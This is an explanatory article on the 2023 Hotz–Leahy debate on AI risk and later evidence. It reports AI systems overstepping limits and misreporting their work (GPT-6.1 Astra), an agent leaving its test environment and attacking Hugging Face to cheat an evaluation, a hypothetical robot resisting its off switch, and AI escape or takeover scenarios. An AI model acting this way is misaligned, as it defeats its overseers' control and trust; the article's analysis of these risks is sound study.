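# The 2023 debate between George Hotz and Connor Leahy on AI risk

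## The debate, its speakers and its reception

In August 2023 the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk hosted a 90-minute debate on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The speakers were George Hotz, an American hacker and entrepreneur, and Connor Leahy, a German-American AI researcher who then ran the AI safety company Conjecture. Both expected machines to become more intelligent than people and thought this dangerous. Hotz feared that a government or a few companies would control the most powerful AI, so he wanted everybody to have it. Leahy feared that nobody would be able to control it, so he wanted development to slow down until people knew how.

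The show streamed the debate live on 3 August and released it as a podcast episode on 4 August. Tim Scarfe, the host, introduced the two men like a boxing announcer and promised each ten minutes to open. He took no audience questions, joking that he wanted to "maximize the carnage". The hosts wrote in a note to the episode that they agreed with neither speaker.

### The speakers

Hotz became known in 2007, at 17, as the first person reported to have unlocked the iPhone from its single phone network. He then hacked Sony's PlayStation 3, and in January 2011 he published the console's private key on his website. Sony sued, and settled that April on condition that he never hack its products again. Both hacks let owners do things with their devices that the manufacturer had blocked, and in the debate Hotz wanted something similar for AI.

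In 2015 he founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems. When the US road safety regulator asked for information about the company's first planned product, Hotz cancelled the product. A month later comma.ai published its driving software, openpilot, for anyone to use. He stepped back from running the company in 2022 and started the tiny corp, which he still runs. It develops tinygrad, a software framework for neural networks, and sells the tinybox, a $15,000 computer for training and running AI models locally. So he had a commercial as well as a political interest in people running AI on their own machines.

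Hotz had also been familiar with worries about AI for years. The computing association USENIX's speaker page *George Hotz* (2016) described him as working on "the last problem humanity will ever have to solve" and estimating that people had about 19 more years on the planet. He told Leahy that in 2014 he had moved to Berkeley, gone to the office of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation around the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and offered to join its "cult". He left convinced that its circle understood practical politics poorly.

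Leahy came to AI safety through open-source AI, where he had done more than most to make language models publicly available. As a student in 2019, he built a setup in his dormitory room to train a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 while OpenAI was withholding the full version. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a research collective that set out to replicate GPT-3 and make the result freely available. Its GPT-J-6B was the largest open-source GPT-3-style model in the world when it was released in June 2021. He co-founded Conjecture in March 2022, and a year later he signed the open letter that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In March 2026 he announced that Conjecture was winding down, and he is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligence.

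### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can do. In the debate, Leahy offered the looser test of whether an AI has what got humans to the moon and what chimpanzees lack, despite how similar the two primates are. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI, and engineers count it in arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Both men used "open-source AI" to mean AI that anyone can obtain and run. Most such models today are "open-weight", meaning that users can download the trained model, though not necessarily the data and code behind it.

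The speakers had more trouble defining alignment, which usually means making an AI pursue what its makers or users want. In a separate podcast interview, the Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3*, Leahy illustrated why this is hard with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It will go through the wall, over the cat and past grandma to reach the machine, because its goal leaves out everything else its owner cares about. In the debate, he used a definition he credited to Yudkowsky: alignment is the thing that, once solved, makes it a good idea to switch on a superintelligence. Hotz objected that this only defined the word as "the good thing".

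Hotz used "alignment" in two senses, and within an hour he said both that alignment was easy and that he did not believe in it. In the narrower sense, an AI is aligned when it is on its owner's side, and he thought that owning the computer and developing the software would ensure this. Whether an opponent can trick or beat the AI was a separate question, which he called exploitability. A chess program that loses, for example, can still be aligned. In the wider sense, alignment meant a weaker mind keeping a stronger one in check, or fitting an AI to human values as such, and he thought this was impossible.

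### The course of the talk

Hotz opened by agreeing with Leahy's best-known line, that humanity is "super, super fucked". He then spoke for five minutes about who would hold the new power. Leahy replied for six minutes, arguing that controlling superintelligent machines is an unsolved technical problem and that people are better at cooperating than Hotz supposed. The point about cooperation led to about 17 minutes on politics, including whether Somalia leaves a person more of a chance than America does, whether a tiger gives up its nature for the food in a zoo, and whether China would beat the United States in a war. Scarfe then asked them to return to AI safety. They moved quickly through hard takeoff, limits on compute, AI-made propaganda and spam, and whether Hotz would publish a dangerous algorithm if he found one. Hard takeoff means a jump from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman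 AI too fast for society to respond. Hotz said he would publish the algorithm. Leahy tried more than once to move from philosophy to what people should do. They spent the last 15 minutes on whether powerful AIs would seek power and whether kindness towards them would help. Hotz said both men would live to see who was right, and they parted on good terms.

### The transcript and the summaries

The podcast published a machine-generated transcript, and anyone quoting from it has to be careful. Many errors are harmless, such as "Mary" for MIRI and "Yak" for "e/acc" (effective accelerationism, a movement for the fastest possible technological progress), but others reverse the meaning. In the transcript of his opening statement, Leahy calls the control problem "unsolvable by any means", then immediately afterwards estimates that a group of smart people could solve it in about ten years. He almost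 certainly said that he did *not* think it unsolvable, and the software missed the negative. The garbled line still appears in the list of best quotes at the top of the document.

Some lines also appear under the wrong speaker's name. Scarfe's interruption about the temperature setting is included in one of Leahy's turns. Near the end, the warning that an AI would by default manipulate its owner appears under Hotz's name, although it finishes a sentence Leahy began. The list of quotes credits Leahy with Hotz's complaint about not understanding what alignment means.

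The podcast's summaries can also mislead. The list of arguments before the transcript includes only Hotz's final position on power-seeking, which in this debate means acquiring resources, options or influence because they help with almost any goal. In the list, he attributes power-seeking to optimisation more than to human goals. At 1:19:29 he had taken nearly the opposite view. He said that powerful optimisers can seek power but do not do so by default, that humans got their appetite for power from evolution, and that an AI with the same appetite would most likely have it because a person had set it that goal. About three minutes later, after Leahy had pressed the point, Hotz withdrew the objection and called power-seeking inevitable in an optimiser, though he did not expect it to emerge from GPT.

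Hotz began the debate closer to the view that AI's pursuit of power reflects human values, and moved under Leahy's questioning to the view that AI will inevitably pursue power. The episode description from Machine Learning Street Talk omits this shift and presents him as holding both views at once. It also describes the two men as agreeing that coordination and balance of power are the key, although Hotz proposed balance of power and Leahy proposed coordination. Hotz granted that governments solve some coordination problems, but he thought that preventing anyone from building a doomsday device would take a tyranny, and said he would rather die.

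### Reception

Few people wrote about the debate. The podcast round-up in the following week's issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, *AI #24: Week of the Podcast* (2023), does not mention Hotz and Leahy. The issue has pages of notes on interviews with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI. It also covers a roundtable with Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz thought inessential.

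The little discussion the debate received took place in small forums. In November 2023, a user on a forum for communist readers posted a long summary of the transcript and asked for a Marxist opinion. One reader gave up at Scarfe's comparison of Hotz to Elon Musk and Tony Stark. Another did not think AGI was conceivable, worried more about an internet full of machine-generated junk, and doubted that software on a consumer's computer could compete with what a rich company can afford to train. A third thought that any country that slowed AI development would fall behind those that did not.

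The user who had posted the summary raised a problem with Hotz's remedy that never came up in the debate. The user argued that if Hotz released an AI under a permissive licence, a powerful organisation could improve it and keep the result private, until the public version could no longer compare. This is a good objection, because Hotz's case needs power to stay roughly balanced, and publication alone does not ensure that. However, a handful of forum users' comments do not show what the wider audience thought of the debate. On another forum, the discussion started from a machine-written digest that misnamed Leahy as "Connelly".

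### Two later debates

Hotz's next debate drew much more comment. On 15 August 2023 he debated Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligent AI to wipe out humanity, for another 90 minutes on YouTube, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as moderator. A day later, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hotz (2023) identified what he saw as an empirical disagreement: whether superintelligent AIs can "solve" the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In that game, two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

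Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs would find a way to cooperate. Hotz was 99% sure that two complex systems in the real world, with limited time, could not. He knew that MIRI had proved cooperation possible for certain simple programs that can read each other's source code, but replied that source code is the last thing a negotiator would hand over. In the same post, he forecast that the rise of thinking machines will be slow and predictable. The question of cooperation also matters to his dispute with Leahy, because AIs that can strike bargains might act together against people. Hotz had told Leahy twelve days earlier that a great many AIs would work toward different goals and thwart one another.

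Mowshowitz wrote a separate post about this debate, *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* (2023). He thought that the first half went well but that the second deteriorated as the speakers wandered among ten or twenty metaphors and talking points. In his view, Hotz mostly changed the subject once Yudkowsky had answered him, and argued as though refuting one step in Yudkowsky's chain of events would prove humanity safe, although Yudkowsky did not rely on most of those steps. In the comments, one reader cited published proofs that cooperation between programs is possible, some of which do not require infinite computing power. Others wanted to see a system that works in practice, and pointed out that a program would first have to know that the code it received is the code its opponent is running. Another reader, who had expected AGI in one to three years, came away expecting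 it in closer to ten.

In *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer agreed with Hotz that timing is important but accused him of an appeal to ignorance for arguing that superhuman AI must be decades away because nobody knows when it will arrive. The viewer also thought the speakers had hurried past the possibility of a very fast takeoff, a point on which they disagreed.

Some of the criticism concerned the format. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, complained that this debate "and all similar debates" fail to isolate the disagreements, so that 90% of the talk is heat. He wanted speakers to find one disagreement, state their positions on it, listen to a rebuttal and decide whether that had resolved it before moving on. He also wanted a public repository of points and counterpoints, beginning with "we have time" and "we don't". One of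 Mowshowitz's readers thought it absurd, given the stakes, that the person warning of catastrophe has to defend a fixed position while the other only raises challenges.

These critics were writing about Hotz's debate with Yudkowsky. Miessler's complaint also fits the first half-hour of the Leahy debate, which was mostly about politics. It fits the end less well, because there Hotz gave up a point after Leahy answered it, and the two moved from asking whether an AI would seek power to asking whether it would succeed against many equally clever rivals.

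Leahy returned to the same podcast in early 2024 to debate Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and a founder of effective accelerationism who uses the pseudonym "Beff Jezos". Verdon was more committed to the movement than Hotz, who had called its position philosophically acceptable in his own debate with Leahy but said he did not belong to it.

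## Leahy's case for slowing down and solving control first

Leahy agreed with Hotz that powerful AI in the wrong hands would be a disaster. He even thought that a superintelligence obeying a sadist would be worse, in a sense, than one that killed everybody to pursue its own goal. But he did not expect anyone to control a superintelligence. He said that unless people solve some very hard technical problems, nobody will have an obedient one, either to oppress others or to defend themselves. Instead, superintelligences will fight or work with one another and ignore humans.

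Hotz had compared people without AI to chickens, which the farmer rules because he is cleverer. Leahy replied that the farmer keeps chickens only for their meat, and that once he finds a better source of it, the chickens will not be around for long. Horses did badly when people stopped needing them for transport. Leahy was still making the argument in The Great Simplification's *TGS 184 Connor Leahy Transcript* (2025), where he said that if a more intelligent species wanted humanity's resources, he would expect it to win. If he is right, Hotz's plan to give everybody an AI fails because the AI will not be on its owner's side.

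### The control problem

Leahy thought the problem was solvable, despite the garbled "unsolvable" in the transcript. Six weeks earlier, he had given much the same ten-year estimate in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023), an interview with Spencer Greenberg on the Clearer Thinking podcast. He said that if the greatest physicists gave up string theory to study neural networks, they would probably work out how the networks function in about ten years.

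They would have to work out why a model does what it does. Programmers write ordinary software, but training produces a neural network as a list of billions of numbers, and Leahy said that nobody knew what the numbers in large models meant. OpenAI had tried hard to stop ChatGPT from saying bad things, but Leahy said Twitter users got round the restrictions in two hours. He attributed this to the still completely unsolved scientific problem of how to control such systems, not to carelessness at OpenAI. ChatGPT could explain quite well what its makers wanted, but the right prompt could still make it do something else.

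Hotz would call that exploitability, not misalignment. When Leahy challenged him to build a language model that nobody could trick in this way, Hotz said he could not, but that he could build one that was on his side. Leahy thought the distinction useful but hard to apply, because someone who sees a system fail may not be able to tell whether it lacked the skill or had the wrong aim.

Conjecture was aiming for something more modest than alignment. Its plan, which Leahy called cognitive emulation, was to build AI that solves problems in steps, as people do, and reliably records its reasoning for each one so that a person could check any part of it. Leahy told Greenberg that this would not make an AI safe in careless hands. He said an aligned system would refuse a request to shoot its user in the foot and bring flowers instead, whereas his would take off the whole leg. He did not know how to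 build an aligned system, or even where to start. He wanted secrecy and delay because, even if Conjecture succeeded, somebody would have to keep its system away from reckless people while researchers used it to work on alignment.

### Why a program would seek power

Leahy based his argument for expecting trouble by default on optimisers, systems that search for the actions that best achieve a goal. He used chess as an example. A pawn is worth about one point and a queen about nine, but nobody has to tell a chess program to value queens. Its only goal is to win, and a queen can do everything a pawn can and more, so a program that plays well will nearly always swap a pawn for a queen if it can. Leahy expected that a researcher with good enough tools could find the circuit inside the program that encodes this preference.

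Outside chess, anything that leaves more options open is the equivalent of a queen. An AI needs to keep running to achieve most goals, and energy, resources and intelligence help with nearly all of them. In the interview with Greenberg, Leahy gives the example of a coffee-fetching robot that stops its owner from pressing its off switch. The robot has no will to live, but it can't fetch coffee if it is off.

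Hotz objected that humans seek power because of evolution. Leahy agreed, but his argument did not depend on an instinct or, as he put it, a fetish for power, and the chess program has neither. Hotz conceded that an optimiser will inevitably seek power, and said he expected people to build the sort of algorithm that leads to power-seeking. He still objected that seeking power is different from getting it, since other people thwart him whenever he tries. Leahy said that someone a hundred times smarter would succeed, and Hotz answered that this holds only if everyone else stays as they are.

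Chess is a favourable example for Leahy. A chess program will fight for a queen, but it will not try to acquire a second computer or stop its owner from closing the laptop, because it evaluates only moves on the board. The argument applies to systems that plan in the real world and don't settle for a good enough result. Leahy expected such systems because developers reward high scores. He said most people try for a certain number of steps and then settle for what they have. He expected AI to be more like speedrunners, who spend years cutting seconds off their time to finish a video game. He granted that someone could build a lazy AI, but nobody was trying to.

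Leahy also doubted that being kind to AIs would help. Hotz said an AI would want to kill him only if he held it back, and he promised to let his AIs be free. Leahy replied that even keeping a person alive holds an AI back, because the person needs food and space. Leahy said an AI that cared about people would accept that limit, and he would consider the problem solved if Hotz could show him how to make one.

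### How fast it could happen

Leahy thought a hard takeoff was unlikely but could not rule it out. In the version he found most plausible, an early AGI discovers an algorithm that is not especially hard to find but that people happen to have missed. The algorithm is orders of magnitude better than any now in use, so efficient that a phone could run human-level AI. The jump would be sudden because people would already own the necessary hardware.

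Hotz granted that this was conceivable but would not bet on it. He said that hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, citing the history of algorithms for factoring numbers, so an improvement of a millionfold or more would shock him. He could believe in tenfold. He also thought that putting a discovery into production takes longer than making it. Even a new superconductor would take about ten years to put into production, he said, and he had learned from running a company how slow such work is. This argument is good for materials and chips but weaker for software that runs on existing machines. Hotz himself later proposed posting such an algorithm to GitHub, the code-sharing site, and expected this to get it to everybody.

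Leahy mainly expected a less abrupt change. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same structure, yet only humans have been to the moon. At some point as their brains grew three or four times larger, primates went from almost no technology to space travel, in a short time by evolutionary standards. He could imagine AI crossing a similar threshold. He suggested to Greenberg that a leap that took a few hundred thousand years between chimpanzees and humans might take two years between humans and AI.

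A few minutes later, Leahy made a second comparison that complicates this one. People today are genetically much like people of 10,000 years ago, he said, but are far better at designing weapons because they have learned better ways of reasoning. If so, reaching the moon took thousands of years of accumulated knowledge as well as bigger brains, and the chimpanzee is weaker evidence that a somewhat larger model would suddenly leap ahead. But the second comparison supports a different worry, that an AI no larger than today's might become dangerous by learning to think better, especially as it would never get tired or bored.

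### The tiny boxes

Leahy then took Hotz's tenfold figure and showed how far it might go. Suppose the two of them discover an algorithm in their basements that is ten times better than anything else. It produces an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, and it runs on a single one of Hotz's tinyboxes. They get a thousand of the machines and set all thousand von Neumanns to work on making the algorithm more efficient. Leahy supposed they might improve it by a factor of two, five or ten. With the highest of these, the total gain is

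10 (the discovery) × 1,000 (the machines) × 10 (the further improvement) = 100,000.

A further twofold improvement makes it 20,000. No single step is extraordinary, and the thousand machines would cost $15 million at the list price.

The result measures computing work, not intelligence. A thousand von Neumanns would be like a very good research institute rather than one mind a thousand times cleverer than von Neumann. Hotz had said earlier that AIs equal to a few humans did not frighten him, even if the humans were von Neumanns. He would worry once somebody could repeat all the computation of human history in a 24-hour training run. Leahy had told Greenberg that a thousand von Neumanns without a conscience could probably destroy the world or at least start a third world war. Greenberg suggested breaking this into stages, in which they could plausibly make a billion dollars, spend it on another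 100,000 von Neumanns, and then build an army of drones.

People with more hardware would still have an advantage if everybody had the algorithm. If the owner of a thousand boxes keeps both the discovery and the improvement secret, the gap between them and the owner of one box is 100,000 to one. Publishing the discovery reduces the gap to 10,000 to one, and publishing the improvement as well reduces it to 1,000 to one, which is the difference in hardware. Openness therefore narrows the gap, as Hotz hoped, but most of the gap comes from money. To address that, Hotz separately proposed a limit on any one organisation's share of the world's compute.

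None of this addresses Leahy's first worry, that the AI in the basement would start breaking out and its discoverers could not stop it. Hotz answered that other powerful AIs would tell it no. Leahy reminded him that the scenario had no other such AIs yet, and Hotz admitted that they would then have "a real problem". Publishing the algorithm would eventually produce other AIs to oppose the first, but if nobody can control the algorithm, it would also produce more AIs that break out.

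### The cap and the pause

In June, on Bankless' podcast episode *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb with Connor Leahy* (2023), Leahy had argued for regulation to buy time. Hotz, who had listened to the episode, told Leahy that he agreed in principle with limiting the compute used to train a model, but that a limit anywhere near GPT-3 or GPT-4 would be far too low. Neither gave a figure. Two weeks before the debate, Leahy's company, Conjecture, had asked the British government in *Priorities for the UK Foundation Models Taskforce* (2023) to prohibit training runs above a "Horizon Threshold" by default and to supervise those above a lower threshold. It didn't give numbers for either threshold.

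That October, *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed a worldwide ban on training with more than 10^24 FLOP, or a trillion trillion operations. Miotti worked at Conjecture as well as ControlAI, so this limit is probably close to what Leahy had in mind, but Leahy did not state it himself. Miotti and Wasil described the limit as around the size of ChatGPT. It was about a tenth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, so Hotz had guessed the range correctly. Their draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would also regulate training above 10^21 FLOP. Governments would review the ban every year, and an international agency could lift it if there were compelling evidence that the agency could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

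Companies have long since passed that limit. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed maximum. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on models above 10^25 FLOP but does not ban them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

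Leahy gave two reasons for a low limit. The first, which he called boring, was caution. He argued that with all of humanity at stake, people should stop for a couple of years, until they have a better theory of how intelligence grows with scale or a breakthrough in alignment. He readily admitted that Hotz's arguments for a higher limit were good. The second was that the compute already in use might be enough to be dangerous. He called GPT-3 and GPT-4 the dumbest possible way to build AI, and thought a training run of the same size might produce something that could outwit humanity if it reasoned well enough.

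But the second reason also counts against relying on a cap. If better algorithms can make today's compute dangerous, a limit near today's level won't stay safe for long. Conjecture and the draft treaty both allowed for lowering the thresholds as algorithms improved, and the treaty would have banned AGI regardless of how much compute it used.

Hotz and Leahy came closest to agreeing on what would justify stopping. Hotz was not scared of language models, because they learn from human writing and give it back "mushed around a little bit". He would be more scared of something as good as GPT-4 that had learned like MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play games without human examples. Leahy was also more worried about a combination of GPT-4 and MuZero than about GPT-4 alone. The transcript then attributes both the line "let's stop" and the agreement that follows to Hotz, so it is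 unclear who said which.

Hotz rejected the argument from caution because he thought it treated a world without AI as safe. He said that world has enough nuclear weapons to blow itself up at any minute. He compared AI to his driver-assistance devices, saying people complain if a device causes one accident and forget that there might have been five without it. Leahy also thought the present was unsafe, and said that stopping AI would leave plenty of other dangers. The car comparison is less convincing for AI because nobody can count the accidents on both sides, and Hotz later accepted that AI would bring a doomsday device sooner. He could still be right that a pause is worse, but his reason would have to be the risk of tyranny rather than nuclear war.

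### Publishing a dangerous algorithm

Leahy asked what would happen if the two of them posted their basement discovery to GitHub. Hotz replied, "Good things for the most part." He said that if they tried to keep it secret, federal agents would take it, and then only the worst people would have it. Leahy agreed that this would be terrible, but asked whether it was more likely to kill everyone than publishing the algorithm, which would then reach the few people online who say they want AI to replace humanity.

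Hotz thought the government was more likely than the fanatics to kill everyone, though he thought the fanatics were more likely to kill a large majority. He argued that killing every last human is hard and would take organised malice for the foreseeable future. He also thought a world government was more likely to bring about mass wireheading, in which people live on artificially stimulated pleasure, and he considered that worse than a war that killed everyone. Leahy said he knew many federal employees and would be surprised if they wanted humanity dead.

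Hotz accepted that publication would give the algorithm to the fanatics as well as everyone else. He compared it to Signal, the encrypted messaging app, which he thought a great good even though terrorists use it. Leahy agreed about Signal but was concerned with the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology makes attack or defence easier. A terrorist with Signal can plan a bombing, but other people can still prevent it, and the damage has a limit. Publishing the algorithm would spare the would-be destroyers Leahy had met on Twitter from having to develop AGI themselves, which he had told Greenberg they were not clever enough to do.

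Leahy imagined a weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen out of pliers and duct tape, which would destroy the universe and against which there was no defence. He asked whether Hotz would still want to distribute power widely. Hotz replied that in such a world "we're dead no matter what", and that this might explain why astronomers have found no alien civilisations. Leahy noticed that Hotz was planning only for worlds in which attack has no advantage over defence, because he considered the others hopeless. Leahy wanted to know whether people could survive in those too.

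A little algebra shows how much depends on the answer. Let *p* be the chance that attack has the upper hand, and suppose that publication is then fatal. Let *q* be the chance that restriction would save people in that case. If defence can cope, let *a* be the chance of a good outcome with publication and *b* the chance with restriction. Publication is the better policy when

(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) > *pq*.

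Hotz in effect sets *q* at zero. Publication is then the better choice whenever *a* is greater than *b*, however likely the kitchen weapon is. With invented values of 0.3 for *q*, 0.8 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, publication is better only when *p* is below one half. So Hotz can treat the offence-defence balance as irrelevant only if he is right that nothing could save people from an easy weapon.

Leahy never said in the debate what he would do with the algorithm. In the interview with Greenberg, he wanted laboratories to stop publishing and to guard any half-safe system with nation-state-level security. That level of security would be hard to provide without the federal agents Hotz feared.

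### Coordination or tyranny

Leahy's answer to the kitchen weapon was coordination, which he regarded as a technology that people can improve like any other. Two male chimpanzees who don't know each other are likely to fight when they meet. By contrast, he had recently seen a video from an eastern European parliament in which one politician screamed in another's face and nobody threw a punch. He thought there would have been gunshots two hundred years ago. He credited laws, institutions and markets with the change, and thought people could design new ones that gave everybody a reason to cooperate on AI.

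Hotz thought fear had made the difference, since he would have a chance against another chimpanzee but has none against the FBI. When Leahy asked whether the two of them could agree not to destroy the planet, Hotz said yes, and he gave the same answer when Leahy added Scarfe. But he thought such agreements worked only within Dunbar's number, the roughly 150 people with whom a person can maintain real relationships. Larger agreements would require "some unbelievable degree of tyranny". Leahy believed he could get many more people to sign a pact against doomsday weapons. Each would give up the freedom to build one, which he did not consider tyrannical.

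If one person with pliers can end the world, an agreement signed by many people is not enough. Somebody would have to watch every kitchen, and Hotz's fear is reasonable in that case. But Miotti and Wasil argued that training a frontier model takes huge quantities of specialised chips in a few large data centres, so inspectors could monitor it without bothering ordinary computer users. A cap of this kind needs far less surveillance than Leahy's example suggests.

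The plan in *Taking control* would still concentrate power, because it would exempt a single international consortium from the ban and let it run the world's only AGI project. Miotti and Wasil saw this as democratic oversight. To Hotz, it would give one group power over eight billion people, like a farmer's power over chickens. A promise that the consortium answers to governments would hardly reassure him, because he fears governments most.

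Leahy has since become more demanding. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Modern CTO, he discussed banning superintelligence outright as perhaps the safest path. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked Washington to back an international means of slowing AI development, because no company could risk slowing down alone.

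Whether any such agreement could work depends on how much compute dangerous AI requires. As long as it takes a data centre, governments can enforce a limit by monitoring data centres. If Leahy's thousand von Neumanns can run on a thousand tinyboxes, or his better algorithm on a phone, governments would have to monitor nearly everyone. Hotz is therefore most likely to be right about tyranny in the scenarios where Leahy's warning is most urgent. Leahy's case for a pause is strongest if dangerous AI is still expensive and people use the pause to solve the control problem before the price falls.

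## The points in dispute and the evidence since

Hotz and Leahy argued about machines that did not exist yet. Companies have since built AI far more capable than GPT-4, and researchers have measured how it behaves, what it costs and who owns the hardware. Some of what the two men said can now be checked, at least for today's systems.

### Whether an AI serves its owner

Hotz thought an AI would side with whoever owned the computer and developed the software, but Leahy thought nobody knew how to ensure this for a powerful AI.

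OpenAI develops its own models and decides how they run, so its experience is a fair test of Hotz's claim. In September 2026 it dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. The tests found that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to describe accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

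Hotz could attribute a successful jailbreak to exploitability. But a model that oversteps its instructions and misdescribes its work has failed at alignment in the narrower sense, which he thought was easy to achieve. The misreporting also undermines his way of telling the two apart. He said that when he wants something from a person, he asks separately whether they are willing and whether they are able. An owner who gets a false account of the work will struggle to answer either question.

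In July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) that the models had not set their own goals. They were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. The shutdown is reassuring, but the lack of independent goals is less so, because Leahy's coffee robot also has only the goal its owner gave it and still goes through the wall.

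Both cases count against Hotz's claim that owning and developing an AI is enough. Most people who run AI at home would be in a weaker position than OpenAI, because they own the computer but did not train the model. The two cases are much weaker evidence for Leahy's prediction that superintelligences would ignore people, since OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra in time to cancel its release.

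### The speed of progress

Hotz expected AI to advance slowly and predictably, while Leahy thought it might cross a threshold and leave people behind within a few years.

In his post of 16 August 2023, Hotz put numbers on his view. He estimated that all the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power and all the world's people 160,000. One zettaflop is 10^21 operations a second, so he was crediting each person with about 20 quadrillion. The gap was

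160,000 ÷ 2 = 80,000 ≈ 2^16.3,

which means that machines had to double about 16 times to catch up. He thought the industry was adding 0.5 zettaflops a year, a quarter of the existing stock, and took this to mean a doubling every four years. Sixteen doublings would then take some 65 years, until the late 2080s. The sum is slightly off even on his own assumptions. He supposed that production would keep pace with the stock, and growth of a quarter a year compounds to a doubling every 3.1 years, which shortens the wait to about 50.

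The real rate has been far higher. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At one doubling every seven months, Hotz's 16 doublings would take nine and a half years, and machines would catch up in early 2033.

Starting from the present stock of AI chips gives almost the same date, although Emberson counted only AI chips and Hotz counted every machine. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts that stock at the equivalent of 21.3 million H100s at the end of 2025. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in AI, so the total is about 21 zettaflops, ten times what Hotz estimated for all the machines in the world. The remaining gap is just under 13 doublings, or seven and a half years.

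The 2033 date is also doubtful, because the chips need electricity. By Epoch AI's figures, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion. Matching Hotz's figure for humanity's computing power would take about 230,000 such centres, which would draw 250 terawatts, more than ten times the power people now use for everything. Chips would have to become much more efficient, and Hotz wrote in the same post that silicon was between 10 and 10,000 times short of the physical limit. If the true figure is 10, even perfect chips would need more power than humanity uses today. Hotz was badly wrong about the growth rate, but he may still be right that machines will take decades to match all of humanity's computing power, although Leahy's thousand von Neumanns would need to match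 only a thousand people.

Software has also improved quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Hotz had told Leahy that a millionfold improvement would shock him but that he could believe in a tenfold one. A millionfold drop in cost would take a little over six years at the slowest rate and about two at the fastest. That drop would come from many improvements, some of them in hardware, so Hotz could still be right that no single discovery will produce a millionfold improvement.

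AI has also begun to speed up AI research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic, and Lorica (2026) summarised the results in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Readers cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

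Outside Anthropic, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong signs of acceleration on three of four measures. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also reported that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for Hotz's description of progress as "predictable" as well as "slow". Still, a doubling of pace falls far short of a hard takeoff, which Leahy himself thought unlikely.

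Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which resemble a kind of system that had alarmed both men. Developers first train such a model on human writing, much as OpenAI trained GPT-4. They then give it problems whose answers a computer can check, and strengthen whatever led to correct answers. In this second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, as MuZero did.

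Reasoning models don't meet Hotz's condition of learning without human examples, because they start with an enormous amount of human text. But they come close to Leahy's combination of GPT-4 and MuZero, which prompted the line "let's stop". Developers went ahead, and no catastrophe has followed. That suggests the combination was less dangerous than feared at the scale companies have tried so far, though it is little evidence about larger systems.

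### The balance of power

Hotz thought that giving everybody AI would keep power roughly balanced, while Leahy thought it would arm people who want to do harm and that nobody could count on a defence.

Leahy also doubted that the public would have comparable AI. Citing his experience of training large models, he told Hotz that much open-source software was far behind what some companies had. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score on a common index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind on 1 December. Earlier releases had similar gaps, such as 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B and 130 for DeepSeek-R1. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an average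 of about four months, meaning the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open ones can.

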